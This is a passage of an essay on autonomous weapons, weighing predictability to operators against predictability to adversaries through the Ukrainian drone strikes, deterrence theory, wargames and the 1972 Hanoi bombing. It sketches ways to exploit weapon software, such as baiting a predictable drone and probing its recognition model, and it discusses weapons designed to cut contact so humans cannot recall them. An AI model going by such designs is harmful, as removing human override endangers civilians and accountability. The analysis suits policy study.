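# Predictability and Unpredictability in Autonomous Weapons: Signalling versus Combat Advantage

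## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to be predictable, and to whom?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. An adversary who understands how the weapon behaves is less likely to mistake a patrol for an attack and more likely to believe a threat, but is also better able to evade, bait or ambush it. Few armies have used autonomous weapons in combat, so most of the evidence on both points comes from crewed forces, security patrols, games and simulations.

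Suppose a coastal state flies a drone along its side of a disputed sea boundary. The drone carries a camera, a recognition program trained on pictures of boats, and two small missiles. Its commander, on shore, knows the patrol orders, the test results and the rules in the software. A radar crew on the other side sees the drone as a dot, and knows its speed, its heading and what similar dots did on earlier nights. Tonight the drone turns towards the boundary. The commander and the crew may disagree about whether that turn was predictable, and even if both say it was, they may mean different things.

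### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what is in use

The definition above is close to the one in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations group of government experts. The draft describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts recorded only a provisional consensus on this wording, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June 2026 and a later final report. In the American debate, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what the term means either.

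The patrol drone fits the definition only if it can launch a missile without anyone's approval, so it does not fit if it finds a boat and then waits for the commander to press a button. The same drone can fit the definition one hour and not the next, depending on its autonomy setting, which is how much it can do without human approval at a given moment.

Much of the recent public record comes from two cases in the war in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Ukrainian forces switched ten drones into a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human making the final decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the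 claim and officially fields no such system.

The evidence for the other case is firmer because investigators had wreckage to examine. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall instead. Drones recovered in the city had no antennas and carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer. Earlier models on both sides used AI only for the "last mile", the final approach after a human pilot has picked the target. Kramer adds that Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems.

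Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is probably about right for November 2026, since activists who want these weapons restricted have little reason to understate their spread. It may soon be out of date, though. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes American preparations for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, which the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed in the autumn.

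### To whom, about what, and when

An autonomous weapon is predictable to its operator when the people responsible for it can foresee what it will do and what effects it will have. It is predictable to an adversary when the adversary can foresee what it will do well enough to plan around it. Lawyers who ask for predictability generally mean predictability to the operator.

A weapon's behaviour may be predictable to its commander, to her opponent, to both or to neither. If a drone flies the same line at nine every evening, the commander and an opposing ship's radar crew can both predict where it will be at half past. If the commander redraws the line each afternoon and keeps it secret, only she can. If the drone's recognition program has a flaw that nobody has found, neither can foresee what the drone will do when the flaw affects it. Worse for the commander, the crew may learn that a certain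 pattern of deck lights makes the drone turn away, when her own testers never tried that pattern. The crew can then predict the drone better than she can and devise a countermeasure, meaning anything an opponent does or builds to defeat a system whose behaviour it has learned.

That last possibility is plausible. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia attack had no encryption, and Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and work out from its code which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. An opponent with a working copy of the recognition software could also test images on it until it misidentified one.

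Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. The radar crew might want to know the drone's purpose (is it watching fishing boats or preparing a strike?), its limits (will it ever cross the line, or fire first?), its tactics (which route, what height, how it closes on a boat) or its timing. The crew needs to know purpose and limits above all when deciding whether to raise the alarm, and tactics and timing to shoot the drone down. Knowing one of these is not enough to predict the others. The Ukrainians who read the code in the wreckage learned what sort of object such a drone would target, but they could not tell from that which gas station would be next or on what day. Kramer also found no clear explanation of why the Russians had picked gas stations for their tests.

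A commander who wants the crew to understand the drone's purpose and limits correctly can send a signal, which is an action or statement meant to change what an adversary believes about one's intentions or strength. For example, the commander could turn the drone back well short of the boundary every night. A more explicit signal is a published declared behaviour envelope, a set of limits on what the system will do that leaves its choices within those limits open. One such envelope would be "It will stay two kilometres from the line and will not fire unless fired upon." The crew would then know where the drone will not go tomorrow, but nothing more about its route.

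Predictability also depends on timing. In peacetime, the crew has months to watch the drone, and the commander may be glad to have it watch. In a crisis, the crew has less time to interpret the same turn towards the boundary and is more inclined to see it as a threat. In war, it wants to destroy the drone. Predictions made in one of these periods may fail in the next, because the commander can raise the autonomy setting or switch to a wartime mode, which a military holds back in peacetime so that an adversary cannot study it. The crew cannot see either change on its radar.

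Software makes such changes easy. According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for it to gain much wider capabilities from an update a week later. An update that makes the crew's observations out of date may do the same to the commander's own test results.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Suppose the drone fires on a trawler that its software has labelled a missile boat. Nobody intended this. The recognition program learned its categories from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, so its engineers cannot tell just by inspecting it how it will classify a boat unlike those in the training pictures. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study from the American research organisation CNA, made the same point about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that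 beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves by learned rules that its own programmers did not know, and Ilachinski thought the same trait "all but guaranteed" to appear in weapons built with similar methods. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

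Error or opacity of this sort does less damage when a person decides whether to fire. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that when an opaque recognition system is used on its own, a human still has to decide what to do next, whereas the same system inside an autonomous weapon can produce mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen. Such an engagement surprises the commander as much as the radar crew across the water, and she may even learn of it later than they do, since they would at least see the explosion. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that when drones fly behind enemy lines under jamming, nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even after the strike.

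An opponent may also mistake a fault for a deliberate act. By Ilachinski's account, one move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue so impressed the world champion Garry Kasparov that it altered his play in later games. Years later, one of the machine's designers suggested that a programming bug had produced the move. This is a single anecdote about chess, but a radar crew could plausibly take a navigation error for a deliberate probe.

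Better engineering would solve only part of the problem. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability from operational predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a machine performs as consistently as its testing record would lead one to expect. Operational predictability is the degree to which anyone can anticipate what the machine will do in a particular place. In the study's example, a drone that maps a network of tunnels may be exceptionally reliable, but the people who send it in still cannot list its actions in advance because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

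The study is six years old and predates both of the Ukrainian cases, but its distinction still holds. The patrol drone could pass every test and its commander would still not know which boats it will meet tonight. The other side would know more than she does about some of those boats, because it owns them and can decide where they go and what they look like. A year after the study, UNIDIR published another report by Holland Michel, on the failures that arise when the data a system encounters in the field differ from the data it was built on. The report called these failures "known unknowns" because operators can be sure that some will occur but cannot say which.

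Secrecy, by contrast, makes the drone predictable to the commander but not to the crew, because only the commander, who redraws the patrol line each afternoon, knows exactly where it will go. Secrecy weakens with use, since the crew learns a little from every flight and can learn a great deal from a crash, as with the unencrypted minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia.

The commander can also randomise tactics, which means choosing routes, timings or methods by chance so that an opponent cannot foresee the next choice. Suppose the drone takes off in one of eight half-hour slots between eight in the evening and midnight, picked at random with equal odds. A crew that knows the slots and the odds still has only a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right slot each night. In game theory, a player that assigns probabilities to its possible actions and draws one at random is using a mixed strategy. Commitment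 means binding oneself to a course of action, or to a mixed strategy, that the other side can observe before it moves.

A random choice need not surprise the commander, because she can make the draw at seven and read the result before take-off. Even if the software makes the draw without showing the result, she has approved all eight slots and knows that a ninth cannot come up. She doesn't know which slot was chosen, but she still knows the range of choices and what each would lead to. Deliberate randomness can, however, add unpredictability that no one intended. Random routes take the drone over more varied water than a fixed route would, which gives its recognition program more chances to encounter something unlike its training pictures.

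The radar crew cannot tell from a single track whether a turn towards the boundary is due to a fault, a secret order or chance.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the next move

Robotics researchers have faced a similar confusion over terms, because people who work next to a robot want to know both where it is heading and what it will do next. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish the terms. Behaviour is legible when it narrows down the goals an observer thinks the machine might have, and predictable when it narrows down the possible plans, given a goal the observer already knows. Readable behaviour, from which an outside observer correctly infers a system's purpose and limits, is close to legible behaviour, which concerns only goals.

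A small grid shows how the two can differ. The patrol drone can move only one square north or one square east at a time. It has three plausible destinations: a buoy three squares due north, just short of the boundary; a foreign radar station five squares due north, beyond the boundary; and a relay mast three squares east and two north, on the home side.

If the drone's first move is east, it can no longer reach the buoy or the radar station, so the crew knows at once that it is bound for the mast. This makes the flight legible, but the crew still cannot predict the drone's next move or the rest of its route. The drone has two squares east and two squares north left to fly, in any order, which makes six routes of equal length.

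Now suppose the commander sends the drone to the buoy. The only route is three moves north, so a commander who knows the goal can predict every move. The crew doesn't know the goal. After two moves north, the drone could still be heading for any of the three destinations, and the third move rules out only the mast. To find out whether the drone is heading for the radar station, the crew has to wait and see whether it makes a fourth move, across the line. The flight is fully predictable to someone who knows its goal, but it is close to the worst choice for a commander who wants to keep the crew calm.

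Chakraborti and colleagues define both properties in terms of what the observer believes. They also note that almost all of the related work they survey assumed a perfectly rational observer, but a radar crew at four in the morning won't reason perfectly. The observer may also be wrong about the drone's goal. A drone could fly the expected route to the buoy, square by square, while recording the radar's frequencies the whole way.

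The commander would presumably like every flight to be plainly not an attack yet hard to ambush, like the one to the mast. On a real coast this is harder to achieve, because the crew uses the same tracks to judge whether the drone will attack and to work out where to ambush it. Two hundred nights of flights that stop short of the boundary are good evidence that the drone stops short of the boundary, but they also let the crew work out where to wait for it. Varying the flights makes an ambush harder, but each unfamiliar turn near the line gives the crew another chance to mistake a flight for an attack. If the commander saves the variation for wartime, the crew can't use what it learned in peacetime to predict how the drone would behave in war, and a crew that suspects this has less reason to be reassured by those two hundred nights.

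## Does deterrence work better when an adversary can predict the machines?

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose the coastal state announces that its patrol drones will fire on any armed boat that crosses the boundary. The opposing navy will keep its boats home if it believes that boats that cross will probably come under fire and that boats that stay home will not. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) draws on the American economist Thomas Schelling to argue that coercion needs both a credible threat, here against boats that cross, and an assurance, here that boats that stay home will be safe. If the drones sometimes fire on boats that never crossed, staying home is less safe and the navy has less reason to do it.

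Both beliefs are predictions about what triggers the drones and what limits them. A state could explain these while keeping the drones' tactics secret. But Schelling also described threats that work even though nobody, including the side making them, can be sure what will happen.

### How a machine could tie its owner's hands

Announcing a threat is easy, so a government that intends to back down can make the same threat as one that intends to fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of signal that can distinguish them. A leader ties her hands by making it worse for herself to back down later, typically through a public threat that voters will punish her for abandoning. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that she can't recover whatever happens next. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff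 with either signal.

Suppose that the coastal state would lose 10 by letting an armed boat cross and 30 by fighting over it. The navy can compare those numbers too, and will expect the state to let the boat through. An expensive exercise near the line suggests that the state cares about the boundary, but it changes neither number. A public promise that the government would lose another 25 by breaking raises the loss from backing down to 35, so fighting becomes the smaller loss. Real military moves usually combine spending with a commitment that is hard to reverse, since sending out a fleet burns fuel and also makes it embarrassing to turn round.

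A machine with fixed rules could commit a state more firmly than a promise. If the drone fires whenever an armed boat crosses and nobody on shore can stop it, nobody can weigh 10 against 30 once a boat has crossed. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Reiter on the extreme case, in which a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

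This deters the navy only if it knows the rule and believes that the drone is switched on and that its owner cannot override it. The last condition is hard to believe because the rule is software, which the owner can rewrite overnight. The drone also has to apply the rule correctly. The threat is weaker if its recognition program misses armed boats, and the assurance that trawlers are safe is weaker if the program mistakes them for armed boats.

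Replacing soldiers with machines may also make a country seem less committed to defending an ally. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Congressional report recommends that the Pentagon replace the American soldiers along the Korean Demilitarized Zone with robotic sentries. The soldiers could not stop a mass invasion by themselves, but they help deter one because an attack would kill some of them, and an American president could hardly ignore those deaths. Robots cannot die, so South Korea might see the change as a weaker American commitment even if the robots fought just as well.

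A small experiment suggests that Leys is right about how people react to the loss of a machine. In 2017 Lin-Greenberg gave seven teams, 28 people with military experience in all, the same scenario, in which another country had shot down an aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that three teams were told the aircraft was crewed and all four people aboard had died. All three approved strikes on the country's forces, and two also sent troops to recover the wreckage and remains. The teams that had lost a drone were much more restrained. Lin-Greenberg, writing in War on the Rocks, took this as a sign that drones can make crises more stable. But this restraint is a problem for a state that wants its drones to deter, since an adversary that expects no reprisal has less to fear from shooting one down.

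Leys considers a way to restore the lost credibility. The United States could program the Korean sentries to strike North Korean targets once a critical mass of troops had crossed the zone, and to cut all communication with American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them off. South Korea would then have good reason to believe the threat. But a computer glitch or a large military exercise might also set off the sentries, so North Korea could no longer rely on the assurance that it would be safe if it stayed on its own side.

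### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tried out some of these ideas in a wargame, and *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, draws on the result. In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

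The players changed their systems' autonomy settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles tying hands, because a ship set to fire by itself gives its captain less chance to hold back. Fukuda's 2020 account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes one such move, in which Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences on full autonomy. China only watched. Perhaps there was little to react to, since a defence that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't threaten anyone who doesn't launch one. And because an autonomy setting does not show on radar, a real adversary might not have noticed the change.

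China then tried to blockade Japan. On its AI's instructions, it sent a single destroyer to close a single port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which took some damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

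Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much.

The lone destroyer is the clearest evidence in the game for the value of predictability. A blockade is meant to make the other side give something up, but this one could not because the Americans had no idea what it was for. The submarine campaign went wrong in a related way. Fukuda suggests that China may have thought it low-risk because its targets had no crews, but Japan and the United States treated it as grounds for sinking a crewed submarine.

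But China, the side that was harder to predict, also had an advantage in the game. According to Fukuda, RAND thought escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. China relied more on machines to make decisions and had more people in harm's way. The Japanese and American approach carried less risk of escalation, but it let China determine when the conflict would escalate.

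One game cannot separate the possible causes of the escalation. RAND's summary attributes inadvertent escalation to the speed of autonomous systems. Fukuda puts more weight on how hard the machines' behaviour was to understand and how easy it felt to attack something without a crew. Japan and the United States also seem to have deliberately chosen the step that first killed people. Different players might have produced a different war, and RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. The game's lessons about crews are also hard to reconcile. Crewed systems may deter better, yet replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. If it does not, Leys's worry about Korea is overdone.

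The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran something closer to a controlled experiment in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the role of Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far Purple had adopted AI. Each player then picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

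The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. But in discussion, the players who lacked information about the adversary's AI worried about this, favoured more diplomatic contact and thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely only once fighting has begun.

This is weak evidence against the value of predictability. With 29 players, only a large effect would have shown up. Purple's moves were also scripted, so a player who understood Purple correctly could not have prevented the next escalation. Knowing how much AI a rival has is also different from knowing what its machines will do when a boat crosses a line.

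### When the signal goes to a machine

Two of Leys's other scenarios concern encounters that neither side can interpret. In one, an American fighter escorted by four autonomous aircraft flies through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort's software classifies it as an imminent danger, and the escort rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys expects both governments to be calmer than if a pilot had died. But he also expects them to send patrols more readily because no pilots are at risk, which would make such crises more frequent but less dangerous.

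The other scenario begins with an autonomous American aircraft firing first at a Chinese air defence system in the South China Sea. The clash destroys both machines, so nobody can recover the logs that might explain it, and a war follows. Before losing its satellites, the United States orders a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles is out of contact and sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off the talks.

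The submersibles are entirely predictable, and China knows they will sink its ships. The United States cannot offer China an assurance, because nothing China agrees to will make the submersibles stop. Predictability therefore helps deterrence only if the machine's behaviour depends on what the adversary does.

Restraint is also hard to communicate to software. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, imagines a commander who slows operations to make room for diplomacy. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also classify a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent strike. RAND similarly expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Some players in the CSIS game were less worried, because they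 thought that direct contact between governments would reduce the danger and that a warning system trained on past crises would rarely predict war, since wars are rare.

People do not read signals reliably either. An article published by the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2023) argues that the United States and China still do not understand each other's deterrent signals well, and that new technology makes this gap more dangerous. A machine whose limits are clear to another machine's designers might even improve on this, though none of these games or scenarios tested that.

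### Threats that leave something to chance

The coastal state can believably threaten to shoot at a boat. It cannot so easily threaten to start a nuclear war over one, because both sides know it would suffer as much as its opponent. Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of war instead, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something that might get out of hand and cannot be sure whether it will. The uncertainty has to come from outside its control, such as from an accident, a third party or a fault in the decision process. For example, suppose a man in a rowing boat wants his companion to row. She will not believe a threat to capsize the boat and drown them both, but she may start rowing if he rocks it.

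Even a small risk of war can deter an opponent. Suppose an opponent gains 4 by pressing on if no war follows, loses 100 if war does follow, and neither gains nor loses by backing down. If the probability of war is *p*, pressing on is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* on average, or 4 − 104*p*. This falls below zero when *p* exceeds 4/104, or about 3.8%. An opponent that maximises its average payoff will therefore back down from a 4% risk of war.

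A threat that carries a 4% risk of war is also less dangerous for the threatener if it has misjudged its opponent. If the threat fails, the threatener still has a 96% chance of avoiding war, whereas a failed ordinary ultimatum forces it to fight or lose face. Schelling thought this especially useful against an opponent who might be too committed to stop or might not control his own commanders.

A risk can also build up over time. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside, which spins once a day until the opponent complies and sets off a total war if the wrong number comes up. If the risk is 1% a week, a three-week operation carries a total risk of about 3.0% and is still worth starting for a gain of 4. A four-week operation carries about 3.9%, which is too much for the same gain. But if an opponent starts the four-week operation anyway and gets through the first three weeks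 without war, only one week at 1% remains, and finishing makes sense. A steady risk is therefore better at discouraging a long operation than at stopping one that is nearly over.

Randomised tactics keep an adversary guessing, which *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) calls the essence of randomising in games of pure conflict. The roulette box is more like an open threat, because in Schelling's example the threatener states the odds and shows the Russians that it cannot stop the box.

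Autonomous weapons could supply the element of chance without a device built for that purpose. Leys compares them to the trading programs that critics blame for "flash crashes", in which each program's sales provoke more sales by the others before any human notices. Two fleets of armed drones near a boundary might provoke each other in the same way, and neither owner could say exactly when its own side would fire first. A government that sent its drones closer, or gave them more autonomy, would increase the risk of fighting for both sides.

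### Leaders who seem mad

Nobody has tested whether predictable drones deter better, but governments have long experience of unpredictable people. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he was obsessed with communism, beyond restraint when angry, and close to the nuclear button. The "madman theory" holds that a leader with this reputation gets more concessions, because a threat that would be irrational to carry out becomes believable.

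*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. It used news reports to measure how far people perceived leaders as mad and compared this with how the leaders fared. A reputation for madness harmed general deterrence, which means keeping others from starting a challenge. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation was sometimes harmful too, though it could help under certain conditions. McManus later reported a coding error in a variable on the balance of military capabilities. Correcting it changed all the main results somewhat but did not change most of the conclusions.

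McManus traces the harm to a commitment problem. In the abstract of *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk at the business school CEIBS, she explains that perceived madness makes threats more credible but also makes it harder to commit credibly to peace, especially for a leader with a very strong reputation for madness. An adversary has little reason to give way if the leader may attack anyway.

These are correlations, and leaders do not get their reputations at random. Repeatedly provoking strong neighbours may both make a leader seem mad and make those neighbours harder to deter. Still, one would expect this pattern if assurances matter as much as threats. Faulty drones might weaken assurances more than an erratic president does, since a president can at least sign a treaty and try to keep it.

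### Automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in a national security magazine article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that nuclear states may be tempted to automate their threats. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. That system was meant for retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a state that uses full automation to get away with an invasion.

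Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, which they published in January 2026. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

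The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated system rated the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Still, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line. Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back.

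The description of the automated system in that experiment said bluntly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin, then repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was again more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

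In October 2024 they gave both versions, in random order, to 117 Members of Parliament. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line under the automated threat. But they did not find that threat more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and they did not think accidents were more likely. The magazine article reports, without this qualification, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

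Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The study did not test either explanation.

Critics of nuclear automation mostly object that a machine might carry out the threat by mistake. Depp and Scharre, in a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, recall that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected a malfunction when his warning system reported American missiles. The system showed suspiciously few missiles, and early warning radars had not detected them. An automatic launcher might have lacked the context to identify the false alarm. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making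 to Machines* (2022), argues that even AI that only supports decisions will be destabilising if it replaces human empathy and intuition. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment over a nuclear launch, but notes that there are no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

Schwartz and Horowitz share much of this concern and say that states should not build such systems. They concede that automation never fully removes human choice, because someone has to switch the system on and then, if the design allows an override, decline to use it. Survey answers may not show how people would act in a real crisis, since respondents risk nothing by giving a brave answer. Results about nuclear threats also may not apply to drones, a question the two researchers leave for future work.

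### What the opponent has to know

The respondents knew exactly what would trigger the automated threat, and intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was real, so the result doesn't favor unpredictability. If anything, the machine was easier to predict than Putin, who might have been bluffing. The automated threat is therefore a case of tied hands. Schwartz and Horowitz also tested a vaguer, more implicit threat on the public and found it less credible and less effective than either explicit threat.

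Schelling's threat also depends on the opponent forming a reasonable estimate of the odds of war, though the opponent does not have to know whether war will come. In the example above, suppose the true risk is 4% but the opponent believes it is 2%. It will expect to gain about 1.9 by pressing on, so it will press on. The threatener will then have exposed both sides to a 4% risk of war without deterring the opponent.

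Unlike a roulette wheel, an opaque recognition program does not have known odds, and its owner may be no better at estimating them than its opponent. Experience would help very little. Over fifty crises, a 2% risk of war per crisis would produce one war on average and a 4% risk would produce two, but nobody will go through fifty such crises to learn which risk they face. As Schelling pointed out, surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe, so an opponent that has got away with something once has learned almost nothing about the risk.

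The opponent must also be able to reduce the risk of war by holding back. If the probability of war when it holds back is *q*, holding back is worth −100*q*, so the opponent holds back only if 104*p* is greater than 4 + 100*q*.

| Risk of war if the opponent holds back | Risk if it presses on must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |

To deter an adversary, the risk of war must be nearly four percentage points higher if it crosses the line than if it doesn't, whatever the starting level. A fault that makes drones equally likely to start a war in either case raises both risks by the same amount, so it makes war more likely without deterring anyone. This calculation illustrates McManus's commitment problem.

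It also casts doubt on Schwartz and Horowitz's suggestion that fear of accidents may help the side making the threat. In their first experiment, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about as much when NATO held back as when it attacked. Under the payoffs in the table, the two increases almost cancel out, yet respondents became less willing to attack. Perhaps they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, or perhaps people frightened of nuclear war don't calculate payoffs this way.

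Under the second possibility, unpredictability might sometimes deter. An opponent that knows only that the risk lies somewhere between 0% and 8% might plan for 8% and back down, and something like this may explain the MPs. But it might equally assume the risk is near 0% and press on, and the threatener cannot tell in advance which it will do. In the RAND game, which is only slight evidence, the Americans' confusion about the lone destroyer did not make them give way.

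The coastal state gains less from leaving its response to chance than a nuclear power does, because it can carry out a threat to sink a boat that crosses. A near-certain response to a known trigger will therefore deter better than a 4% chance of one. Uncertainty would let the state threaten something larger, such as a war that begins when the two sides' drones collide at night, but it would also run that risk itself on every patrol.

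## How do opponents exploit behaviour they can predict?

Suppose the patrol drone follows a sensible rule of dropping to 200 metres and circling for a closer look whenever a small boat fails to answer its radio call. After watching this for a month, the radar crew across the water can predict that the drone will descend within about three minutes of meeting a silent boat. Their navy then looks for a situation in which descending would be a mistake, such as when the boat carries a hidden machine gun, and creates it by sending out such a boat with its radio off. If the gun destroys the drone, the navy can repeat the trick on the replacement until the coastal state changes the rule.

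The crew needs only one dependable reaction that it can trigger, and doesn't have to understand the software or predict most of what the drone does.

Such a rule can do very well in testing. Suppose that in 100 ordinary encounters with silent boats, the drone identifies 99 of them and an armed smuggler shoots it down once. If an identification scores 1 and a lost drone scores −20, the rule averages (99 − 20)/100, or 0.79 per encounter. But the navy can make every encounter end in a lost drone, and the rule then scores −20 each time. The test average applies only when boats turn up by chance, so it doesn't predict how the rule will perform against boats that an opponent sends.

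Each use of the trick also warns the commander. If she needs three losses to spot the pattern, the navy will get about three drones. The navy might prefer to save the trick for one night when it matters more. Air defence history has examples of both repeated use and saving a trick for later.

### Hanoi, December 1972

In December 1972 Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi to force North Vietnam back to peace talks. On the first night they came from the northwest in a single line, at one altitude, 30 to 60 seconds apart. Drenkowski and Grau, in *Patterns and Predictability*, give the losses night by night from US Air Force records. These are the nights on which the bombers attacked Hanoi:

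| Night in December | B-52s sent | Lost | How they flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18/19 | 129 | 3 | One line, one altitude |
| 19/20 | 93 | 0 | Same times, routes and altitudes |
| 20/21 | 72 | 6 | Same again |
| 21/22 | 30 | 2 | Same way in, new way out |
| 26/27 | 120 | 2 | Four approach routes, seven attack routes, varied altitudes and spacing |
| 27/28 | 60 | 2 | Several headings, widely separated altitudes, varied exits |
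| 28/29 | 60 | 0 | Met by few missiles |

North Vietnamese fighter pilots knew the route the B-52s would fly, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*. They reported the bombers' altitude to missile crews, who fired unguided missiles at where they expected the bombers to be. The B-52s carried radar jammers, but jamming does little against unguided missiles.

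The Americans flew in a narrow corridor to reduce the risk of collisions in the dark, according to the museum. In HistoryNet's account, an officer told crews that headquarters used common routes and altitudes "for ease of planning", and a listener retorted that the plan also made it easier for the enemy to shoot them down. The regular flight paths that helped the Americans coordinate their bombers also helped the missile crews predict where the aircraft would be.

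After releasing its bombs over Hanoi, each B-52 made a hard turn that pointed its jamming antennas away from the area with the most missiles. Brigadier General Glenn Sullivan, who commanded the B-52s at U-Tapao in Thailand, later called the turn "the murder point". Drenkowski and Grau trace it to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, where the aircraft had to escape the blast of its own weapon. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, went on teaching the turn for 30 years and almost always used it with conventional bombs too. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in Vietnam, saw no purpose for it over Hanoi.

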